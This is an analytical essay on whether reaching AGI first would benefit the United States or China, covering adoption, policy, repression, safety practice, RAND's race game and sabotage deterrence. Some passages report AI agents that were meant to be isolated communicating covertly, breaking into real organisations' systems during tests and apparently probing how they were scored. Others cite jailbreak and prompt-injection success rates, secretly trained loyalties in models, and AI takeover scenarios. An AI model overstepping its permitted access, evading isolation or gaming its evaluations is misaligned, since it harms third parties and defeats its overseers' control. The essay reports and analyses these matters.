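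China also has more of the machines that turn designs into goods. It accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the same article. Ding's finding that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt robots can still be true, because China has almost five times as many workers as the United States. It can buy more than half of the world's new robots and still have many factories without any. Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. Officials expected China to produce 100,000 of them in 2026, according to Global Times' *More than 30% of China’s large industrial enterprises have adopted AI* (2026). That is about one for every 7,700 workers in China.

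The evidence on skilled adopters is less clear. Qian and Liu cite a survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese organisations regularly used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. But 24 per cent of American organisations had automated whole processes or redesigned them around AI, compared with 19 per cent of Chinese ones. Such changes probably matter more for national power than regular use does, because asking a chatbot an occasional question does little for output.

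Qian and Liu also simulate the two economies and find that China could catch up with the United States and partly overtake it. This result follows partly from their assumption that AI capability grows faster in China, at a rate of 0.38 compared with 0.30 in the United States. They took the Chinese rate from the spread of the internet between 2001 and 2011, and set the American rate lower because of the survey.

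CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* warns that American companies' use of Chinese models leads people to credit the United States with adoption that depends partly on China. But the American company still gets the higher output, and a Chinese lab whose weights it downloads for free may earn nothing. Ding distinguishes between inventing a technology and benefiting from it, and in this case the United States benefits from a model developed in China.

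### China's AI Plus policy

Beijing's main tool for speeding up diffusion is AI Plus, a policy announced in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet. It promotes AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and global cooperation. More than 70 per cent of the relevant market should use new intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). The goal for 2035 is an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". A separate plan for manufacturing calls for 1,000 model enterprises that others can copy, according to a translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

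These targets are easier to meet than they sound because a phone can count as an intelligent device. Officials expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones in 2026. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and others also attracted some of their users by spending tens of billions of yuan on subsidies for AI services, including very cheap drinks ordered through a chatbot, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026). Such orders raise the number of AI users without making the economy noticeably more productive.

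Public use is nonetheless growing quickly. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025 and more than 700 million six months later, over half the population. Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of users used it to answer questions and 32.5 per cent used it for work summaries, minutes or slides.

Progress in industry is harder to judge. In July 2026 officials said that more than 30 per cent of large industrial enterprises had adopted AI. Later that year an official gave the same figure for larger manufacturers, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Both figures are minimums, so they do not show how much adoption grew in between. Global Times also names high costs and fragmented uses as obstacles. For instance, a model that inspects car doors may need substantial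 new work before it can inspect textiles.

AI Plus gives China an organised way to find such problems and finance solutions, and the State Council was still pressing for more practical applications in October 2026. The United States relies more on companies to decide where AI is worth using. This may avoid some useless projects, but it works badly when the government is the customer. According to the Cipher Brief article, the American military can take over a year to certify a vendor and its model. If the United States led by seven months, its military could still be waiting for approval when China reached the same capability.

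Which country could turn AGI into national power faster depends on what is scarce. If AGI arrived soon and most of its early work needed only computers, the American advantage in chips would count most. If the gains came mainly from making things, China's factories and power stations could matter more. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, makes a similar argument in a letter that the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes. He thinks the United States needs to generate more electricity, revive manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI. Otherwise, he warns, China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

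### Five races that could have different winners

Kahl and Jim Mitre divide the competition into five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of their July 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article. They think the United States could win the race to the frontier and still lose the larger contest.

| Race | Position according to Kahl and Mitre |
|---|---|
| Inventing the most capable AI | The United States has a narrow and fragile lead |
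| Using AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies | China has a structural advantage because the state requires civilian companies to share technology with the military, while American procurement is slow |
| Using AI throughout the economy | The United States is stronger in software, China in manufacturing and robots |
| Supplying the world's chips, data centres, models and standards | American companies concentrate on wealthy countries, which leaves room for cheap Chinese systems in poorer ones |
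| Cutting corners on safety | Both are tempted, and both should want to avoid this race |

The judgement about the military race is the hardest to check, because a legal duty to share technology does not guarantee that Chinese officers use it well, and the Chinese armed forces publish little about their failures. The races also affect one another. More chips help a country invent models, run them in its economy and sell them abroad, and an AGI that could redesign factories might help the United States catch up in manufacturing.

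In his January 2026 essay, Kahl expects neither country to win outright. He describes an asymmetric bipolarity in which American companies lead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and infrastructure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* adds the possibility that a country that builds no frontier models might gain more economically than either the United States or China.

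### What rewards the first country

The Harvard economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, does not think the AI race has a finish line. In a September interview, Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he compares AI developers to car makers raising top speeds from 300 to 400 to 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers would care, but most people would be content with a car that does 100. Similarly, the best model may matter to fewer and fewer users, while the wider economic effects depend more on how people use AI in their jobs.

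The comparison works for tasks that existing models already do well, such as summarising a report. It works less well for AGI, which could do jobs that earlier systems cannot. A country might lose little by waiting seven months for a somewhat faster research assistant, but the same wait could matter if the new system was the first that could run a laboratory on its own. Even then, the follower would usually start receiving the benefits seven months later.

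Furman makes an exception for cyber security and military espionage, where the second-best model "just may not work". In these fields, what matters is how a country's capabilities compare with its rival's. A flaw in a computer system is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it, so the country with the better model can exploit flaws its rival has not found and repair its own before its rival can exploit them. Some of the gains could also outlast the lead. A country keeps the documents it has stolen even after its rival catches up, and its hidden access to a network can last until the owner discovers it. A lead of months could therefore matter a great deal in espionage even if it made almost no difference in manufacturing.

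An AGI lead of a few months would be worth more if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan than if they were at peace. Wang points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones build superintelligence. Sam Roggeveen, who discusses Wang's letter for the Lowy Institute, replies that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. He finds it less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War.

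Furman's other exception is the stock market, because investors may value the companies with the best models very highly. Part of that value could disappear if rivals offered similar models and drove prices down. Customers in every country would then get much of the benefit, and investors in the leading country would bear much of the loss.

An early supplier can benefit for longer if its technology becomes a standard. Once thousands of companies have built products around one way of connecting AI to other software, the supplier of a better alternative has to persuade all of them to change. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory by adoption, saying the United States would be winning if 80 per cent of the world used American technology and losing if 80 per cent used Chinese technology.

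But standards favour the supplier that gains users early, which may not be the first to reach a capability. Chinese open-weight models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times by July 2026, according to Chinese officials in Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). That is more than the world's population, so it must include many repeat downloads and is a poor count of users. But it suggests that many developers are building on Chinese models, even though American ones score higher.

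An early advantage can also last if customers find it hard to switch suppliers. Furman doubts that chatbots have many such customers. Everyone had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, he says, but one person can use Claude while another uses ChatGPT, and switching has so far been fairly easy. Switching would be harder for a government that runs its tax system on one supplier's data centres, because it would have to move its records and retrain its staff while still collecting taxes. China could win such a customer with a cheap, adequate system even if its best models were months behind, and an American AGI would then have to be good enough to justify the switch.

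## What would differ if China led instead of the United States

Politicians usually claim both that reaching AGI first would bring great power and that the world would be much worse off if China held that power instead of the United States. The second claim could be false even if the first is true. In his September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). He expected Chinese projects to risk losing control of their AI in ways that American companies were "carefully preventing". If the projects kept control, he thought they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

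### Repression with fewer people

A government normally needs police to arrest dissidents, censors to read messages and soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. Rulers have fallen when enough of these people refused. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that powerful AI could remove the need for human enforcers. AGI could also do much of the work that a state taxes, so a government would have less economic reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it supports export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, but the mechanism is still plausible.

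China has already built part of such a system. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security services combine facial recognition, biometric records and intercepted communications. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report (Remler, 2026), describes a dataset leaked from a server linked to Baidu. The dataset contained instructions for language models to sort online content into 38 categories, with political, social and military content among the highest priorities. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, and a company that objects cannot appeal to an independent court.

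Much of this repression would continue if the United States led. As Remler acknowledges, a better American model does nothing to protect people in China from AI surveillance, and models several months behind the frontier can already sort messages. For most Chinese people, an American lead would change little unless Washington used it to weaken their government or cut off its supply of chips. Which country reaches AGI first matters more to people outside China, because Beijing could reach them by exporting its systems or using force.

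### Exported surveillance and built-in censorship

In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel explains that the Chinese state is a large, captive customer for surveillance technology, and that companies can then sell the products they develop for it abroad through the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of technology projects in other countries. Drexel wants democracies to create a fund for technology that strengthens open government, worth 15 per cent of what China spends on authoritarian systems. But he says that American companies abroad often accommodate authoritarian uses of technology, and sometimes actively support them. An American lead would not end the trade in surveillance technology unless the US government also restrained its own exporters.

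He expects the leading powers to shape norms in other fields too, including autonomous weapons and human genetic engineering. He thinks China's record of reproductive control is a warning about what it might permit once AI makes genomes easier to alter. There is little evidence yet to test this forecast.

There is more evidence about censorship. CAISI asked several models 190 questions in Mandarin and English about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, including the Tiananmen Square massacre and China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s. It ran the models on local computers, so any slant came from their trained weights rather than a filter on the developer's website. CAISI scored the models by the percentage of Communist Party talking points in their answers.

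American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent, according to Remler. DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3 per cent in Chinese and 0.9 per cent in English. An updated version released four months later scored 25.7 and 15.9 per cent. In a later round, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 25 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B about 14 per cent.

Remler concludes that Chinese models become more closely aligned with the party in each generation. The two DeepSeek versions fit this pattern, but they come from one company, and Alibaba's model scored lower than the updated R1 even though CAISI reported on it later. The test also measures what models write, which may differ from what readers come to believe. A foreign developer can retrain an open-weight model to remove the slant, though Remler says researchers still need to study how much of the slant survives retraining.

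Bias could do more harm in systems that act than in systems that only answer questions. The security company CrowdStrike found that when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws. DeepSeek may not have intended this, since training data can produce such behaviour by accident. But if a foreign ministry relied on an AGI to write its software and draft its policies, such a bias would be much harder to notice than a chatbot's refusal to discuss Tiananmen.

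### What China might do abroad

The case for preferring an American lead is strongest for Taiwan. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, describe a DeepSeek-powered system that builds psychological profiles and runs influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to Remler, the company's clients include the Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. Neighbours that have territorial disputes with China also have reason to fear it gaining much better weapons.

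The country that leads in AI could use it to hack other countries, even distant ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help, and Anthropic released it first to selected partners so that they could make repairs. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. Chinese companies must report software flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, so part of the difference is whose computers would be at risk.

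Aschenbrenner goes much further and warns in *Situational Awareness* that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, calls Amodei's argument strange because he concedes that Chinese people would be the most likely victims of their government's AI. A government that treats its own citizens brutally may not want to rule other countries.

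A country's behaviour abroad is a better test of the danger it poses to other countries, and the United States does not clearly pass it. Since 1979, when China invaded Vietnam, the United States has fought many more wars far from its borders than China has. In the first 24 hours of its 2026 strikes on Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, and they reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help choose targets.

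China's restraint may reflect a lack of power. In the debate over Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome*, one argument is that countries tend to become aggressive once they are rich and well armed, even if they seemed passive before. Another is that China would obviously take over the world if a monopoly on superintelligence made this easy and required almost no sacrifice. But if power makes any country aggressive, it would make the United States aggressive too, so this argument gives people outside the United States no reason to prefer an American monopoly.

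The only comparable case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to conquer the Soviet Union. This is some evidence that American institutions restrain a government with a temporary monopoly, though the United States also had few bombs at first and a public tired of war. China has never had a comparable monopoly, so nobody knows how it would behave with one.

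Amodei has proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that support the coalition. The coalition's adversaries would eventually have to "give up competing with democracies", according to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. People who value elections may greatly prefer this to Chinese dominance, but the Chinese government would still see a rival using overwhelming force to dictate its future.

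### Who in Washington would hold the power

An American lead would put AGI in the hands of particular officials and executives, who might not remain answerable to voters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper. Someone trying to seize a government illegally usually needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least stand aside, but AI could replace them.

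Davidson and colleagues describe how this might happen even in an established democracy. A head of government could fill the armed forces and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. Staff at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would then pass into every military and government system built on it. A small group could also keep the best model to itself and use it to plan a coup or hack its opponents. They recommend that military AI refuse illegal orders, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that no single person or company control access to the most powerful systems.

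This is the mechanism Anthropic fears in China, applied to a country that still has elections and independent courts. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, partly accepts the point. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he wants democracies to rule out using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and worries that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". Anthropic also had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

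The United States still has more checks on power to lose than China, where a small group already rules without competitive elections. A coup in China might change the rulers without removing many checks on them. The value of an American lead depends on how likely American checks are to survive AGI. If a small, secret project built AGI, few judges or members of Congress would know enough about it to intervene, and an American lead could lose much of its advantage over a Chinese one.

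### Countries that would lead in neither case

China presents its position as a defence of countries outside the race. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. Remler thinks the initiative is really based on state sovereignty, which would let each government control AI at home as Beijing does. He also argues that China prefers to negotiate at the United Nations because it can win over developing countries there and exclude non-governmental organisations.

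Poorer countries may benefit from China's policy whatever its motives. Chinese companies offer capable models for free. CNAS (2026) estimates that the Chinese share of global AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent a year later, although nobody has a complete count of what private data centres run. Drexel reports that many poorer countries are sceptical of the American emphasis on existential risk and suspect that strict safety rules would keep them from using AI fully, much as the nuclear powers kept nuclear technology for themselves.

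A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to fear that a foreign company will cut it off. Remler argues that the government can still become dependent, because switching might take years once it has adapted the model to national data. Closed American models create a more direct dependence, because the supplier can raise its prices or withdraw access at any time.

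Europe shares more of America's political institutions, but it might also do badly under either leader. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, warn that the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. The EU hosts only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its AI companies are six to 12 months behind the frontier. They also note that Europe depends on American security guarantees and has recently had disputes with Washington over trade and technology. But they describe China's material support for Russia during the invasion of Ukraine, which gives most European governments a strong reason to prefer an American lead.

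### If nobody can control the system

These comparisons assume that the leading country can direct its AGI. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, rejects this assumption in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his reply to Amodei's plan for a coalition. He argues that companies are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it, and that AGI could soon produce a superintelligence that no government could direct. The race would then end badly for both countries, whichever finished first. He recommends that each country, in its own interest, stop its companies from building AGI until they can show they can control it, while letting them continue to develop narrower AI tools.

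Bauschard finds a related contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he treats the same systems as tools that a state can reliably control.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on control. Let *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>C</sub> be the chances that control holds if the United States or China leads, and let *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>C</sub> be the value of the outcome in each case if it does. If a loss of control is worth zero whoever causes it, the benefit of an American lead over a Chinese one is

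*q*<sub>A</sub>*V*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>C</sub>*V*<sub>C</sub>

The figures below are invented.

| Chance of control, United States | Chance of control, China | Value if the United States keeps control | Value if China keeps control | Benefit of an American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 100 | 40 | 54 |
| 5% | 5% | 100 | 40 | 3 |
| 30% | 20% | 100 | 40 | 22 |
| 30% | 20% | 100 | 100 | 10 |

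Tegmark's argument resembles the second row, in which it hardly matters which country leads because control will probably fail either way. The last two rows represent the usual reply, that a more careful leader is less likely to lose control. If that is right, even someone who thought the two governments equally good would prefer the more careful one to lead.

But in the third row, raising the American chance of control from 30 to 60 per cent would add 30 points, more than the 22-point difference between an American lead and a Chinese one. Someone who accepted those figures should care more about how safely the United States builds AGI than about whether it gets there first.

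China might be the more cautious leader, because a party determined to keep power has a strong motive to stop any system that might take it away. Beijing has already accepted slower AI progress by keeping out American chips. But this motive helps only if leaders hear about problems in time. Officials under pressure to catch up might hide a failure, and an engineer who warned the public could face punishment. In the United States, Jacob Coxon was able to leave Anthropic and describe his fears to the Associated Press.

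### Safety practice in 2026

China's formal requirements are stricter in one respect, since developers must register AI products for the public and pass a government security assessment before release. Remler regards these rules as an instrument of political control, and a 2025 Chinese safety framework does list "challenges to existing social order" among the risks. Some Chinese experts also work on the dangers that concern researchers elsewhere, and the country has an AI safety institute (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

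Chinese companies disclose much less about safety than the leading American ones. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI and other testers also found weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
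|---|---|---|
| Complied with openly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Fell for attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads | About 77% (R1) | 27% (o1-preview) |
| Followed malicious instructions while working as an agent | 12 times as likely | Baseline |

Other Chinese companies' safeguards have also varied greatly between releases. Tencent's models went from refusing 98 per cent of a set of harmful biology questions to refusing 6 per cent, and ByteDance's went from 96 to 7 per cent. The rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the falls. Remler infers that the companies add safety measures to match published scores, but the recovery also shows that they can improve when outsiders test them. Most of these results are for models from 2025 and may not apply to later ones.

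Refusal tests measure whether a model helps a malicious user. They are much weaker evidence of whether a developer can control an agent acting on its own, and the most alarming public evidence on that question in 2026 came from American companies.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

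These incidents make it hard to accept Amodei's description of American companies as "carefully preventing" such risks. Competition may have contributed to the incidents. Miles Brundage argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that rapid AGI development encourages companies to cut corners. But OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and both companies published accounts of what happened.

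The lack of similar reports from China is poor evidence that Chinese companies control their agents better. Those agents are less capable at hacking, and a company there might keep such an incident secret. To compare the two countries fairly, outside investigators would need to examine Chinese agents as closely as METR examined OpenAI's. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology does test models, but Remler reports that it publishes only brief results without naming the companies.

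## What believing in a first-mover prize makes states do

Governments have to decide how fast to build AGI before anyone knows what being first is worth, so they act on what they believe. If Washington and Beijing both expect the winner to take everything, each has a reason to hurry and to take risks with safety, even if they are wrong. In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when this reasoning makes both countries race.

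### RAND's model of the race

Two countries each choose between a steady pace and a faster one with less attention to safety, and neither knows the other's choice. The country that builds AGI first receives *A*, and the other adopts the technology later and receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the country that keeps the steady pace comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, each loses *c*, which represents the added danger of uncontrolled AGI, misuse or war.

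A country that races while its rival holds back raises its own chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The table shows each country's average result for the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, which make the left side of the formula equal 12.

| Country 1 | Country 2 | Results if *c* = 5 | Results if *c* = 20 |
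|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 70 and 70 | 70 and 70 |
| Races | Holds back | 77 and 53 | 62 and 38 |
| Holds back | Races | 53 and 77 | 38 and 62 |
| Races | Races | 65 and 65 | 50 and 50 |

When *c* is 5, each country does better by racing, whether or not the other does. So both race and get 65, though each would have got 70 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 20, a country that raced alone would get 62 instead of 70, so if both are holding back, neither has a reason to start racing. But once both are racing, a country that slowed down alone would get 38 instead of 50, so the race continues.

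When *c* is 20, a country's better choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. Racing is worth 12 to the country whatever the rival does, but it adds the cost *c* only if the rival would otherwise have held back. If *h* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when *h* is greater than 12 ÷ *c*. That threshold is 60 per cent when *c* is 20 and 12 per cent when *c* is 100. When *c* is 5, racing is better even if the rival is certain to hold back.

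Overestimating the prize for coming first can be enough to make countries race. Suppose second place is actually worth 85, because the follower gets AGI within months and uses it well. The left side of the formula falls to 3, which is less than the *c* of 5, so both countries could safely hold back and get 92.5 each. If they wrongly believe that second place is worth 40, they race and get 87.5 each.

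In reality, countries make this choice repeatedly. In RAND's repeated version of the game, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, which ends the game, and until then both countries gain something from ordinary AI. When *c* is 5, racing alone brings a net advantage of 7 if AGI arrives. If each country keeps to one pace throughout and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, steady development has to bring only about 0.8 more per round than racing to offset that advantage. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to bring 7 more per round, so restraint gets harder as AGI seems closer.

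Each country can also threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. This threat can preserve restraint if AGI looks distant and both countries earn more in the meantime by holding back than they would if both raced. They may not earn more by holding back when customers want the newest models. Each country must also be able to notice cheating, and the threat fails if one cheats and builds AGI before the other can react.

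### How well the model fits the United States and China

Abraham and colleagues list many of the model's simplifications, including the assumption that only one country builds AGI. Chinese companies have matched most American models within a year, so the follower would probably soon have an AGI of its own. *A* − *B* would then be the value of a head start of some months, which could be large in espionage and small in manufacturing.

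The model also treats the countries as equals. Suppose instead that the United States would come first 80 per cent of the time if both chose the same pace. If it raced alone, its chance might rise to 90 per cent, a gain of 6 with the prizes above. If China raced alone, its chance could rise from 20 to 40 per cent, a gain of 12. If *c* were 8, only China would have a reason to start a race, but once it did, the United States would do better by joining in.

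In the model, both countries agree about the prizes and the danger. If they disagreed, the less worried government could cause both to race. For example, if Washington put *c* at 5 and Beijing put it at 20, Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing's best reply would be to race too.

The model's most important assumption may be that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If one racer lowered each country's payoff by 5 and two racers lowered it by 20, a country facing a racer would get 53 by holding back and 50 by joining in. Each would then want to race only if the other did not, as in a game of chicken, and "they are racing, so we must" would no longer follow. The model also has governments choose at the same moment, whereas real governments watch each other and respond. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper,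 treats the competition as a series of interactions.

### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger grows with the prize, whereas in RAND's model *A* and *c* are independent. If superintelligence could overpower any army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it, and a rival would have good reason to attack before it was finished. With *x* at 0.3, racing is worthwhile only if *c* is less than a fifth of *A* − *B*, so making the prize ten times as large doesn't change whether a state should race if the danger also grows tenfold.

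They describe three dangers that a winner would have to avoid: a war to stop its project, a loss of control over the superintelligence, and the people in charge using it to end democracy at home. If a country had a 70 per cent chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all three would be 34 per cent.

A country could avoid the danger of attack if its rival did not understand what superintelligence was worth, but people who favour a race assume that China does understand. The country could try to keep its project secret, but this is hard with such large data centres. The rival might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader might lose.

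Katzke and Futerman therefore think the countries face a trust dilemma (the right-hand column of the table) and that inspections could give them enough trust. They expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say the opposite in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely integrated that inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets.

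The AI industry of 2026 looks more like Vaynman and Volpe's description. The most capable models are commercial products, and a model that writes software for customers can also help design its successor. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. That might reduce fears about weapons, but Beijing would still not know how fast an American company was training its next general model.

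Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race. They deny that this is certain, and point out that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. They also list five separate routes to catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AGI, deliberate misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that together cause society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems through competition. Someone who finds a takeover far-fetched may still fear a preventive war.

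A good argument for speed is that safety researchers need powerful models to study and may eventually need AI to do much of the research. Slower progress would delay both. But this doesn't justify a race, because researchers would get newer models with less time to study each one.

Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race. They doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They recommend that each country share its methods for controlling AI, since nobody gains if a rival loses control. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

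In RAND's game, safety research that cut *c* from 20 to 5 would make a race less harmful, with each country getting 65 instead of 50. But it would also tempt two countries to race if they had been holding back and getting 70 each. Shared safety research is therefore most clearly useful if a race is already under way or the countries have another way to keep themselves from racing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

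Countries might also hold back because they expect a rival to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

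They fear that officials in a race would accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

The methods they describe escalate in stages. A government would begin by spying on a rival's AI developers. It might then covertly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would come last. In RAND's terms, the prospect of sabotage makes racing less likely to succeed. If that prospect raised *x* from 0.3 to 0.45, the advantage of racing would fall from 12 to 3, and restraint would be stable even with *c* at 5.

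Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists, because above-ground data centres cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, to build them far from cities, and to make clear which projects would provoke an attack.

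Rendall and colleagues are not sure that cyberattacks would stop a rival's AI project. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless computing project. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They cite several critics of MAIM, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

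Secrecy weakens the deterrent further. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs are so unpredictable that the victim may mistake sabotage for bad luck. But a government that blames bad luck has no reason to stop. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate.

MAIM also requires governments to recognise a dangerous project in time. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge a model still in training, and in 2026 AI experts could not agree whether GPT-6 Astra was an AGI even after OpenAI had released it.

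Karl Mueller and his RAND colleague Frelinger propose almost the reverse of MAIM in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. An attack that would achieve little is less tempting, and a country that can survive one has less reason to panic. The drawback is that a country with well-protected data centres would also find it easier to race.

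### The case for moving quickly

In her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other can do. She thinks the usual fear of a race is misplaced. Governments that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

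Faster progress would shorten the uncertain period. Kreps thinks that once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret a blockade or new sanctions. If both sides' simulations gave similar forecasts, the two governments would be less likely to misread each other.

Her historical example supports only part of this argument. The crises she mentions all happened after the United States had built the atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years after the first Soviet test. Uncertainty may well have made these crises more dangerous, but it continued after the new weapon arrived. Rival AGIs would also keep improving, so each government would still have to guess what the other's newest system could do.

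Kreps argues for fast, moderately transparent development, with published test results and visible use of computing power. She admits that a country that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not, and that a race therefore gives both reason to hide their progress. The speed she wants could undermine the transparency that is supposed to make development safe.

Miles Brundage, who wrote the next chapter, finds that competition already leads companies to take less care. Two years before he wrote, AI companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model. He says better testing methods explain part of the change, but if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release.

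The two also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps put AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is even roughly right, hurrying would remove little uncertainty and leave less time for safety work.

### How beliefs change decisions

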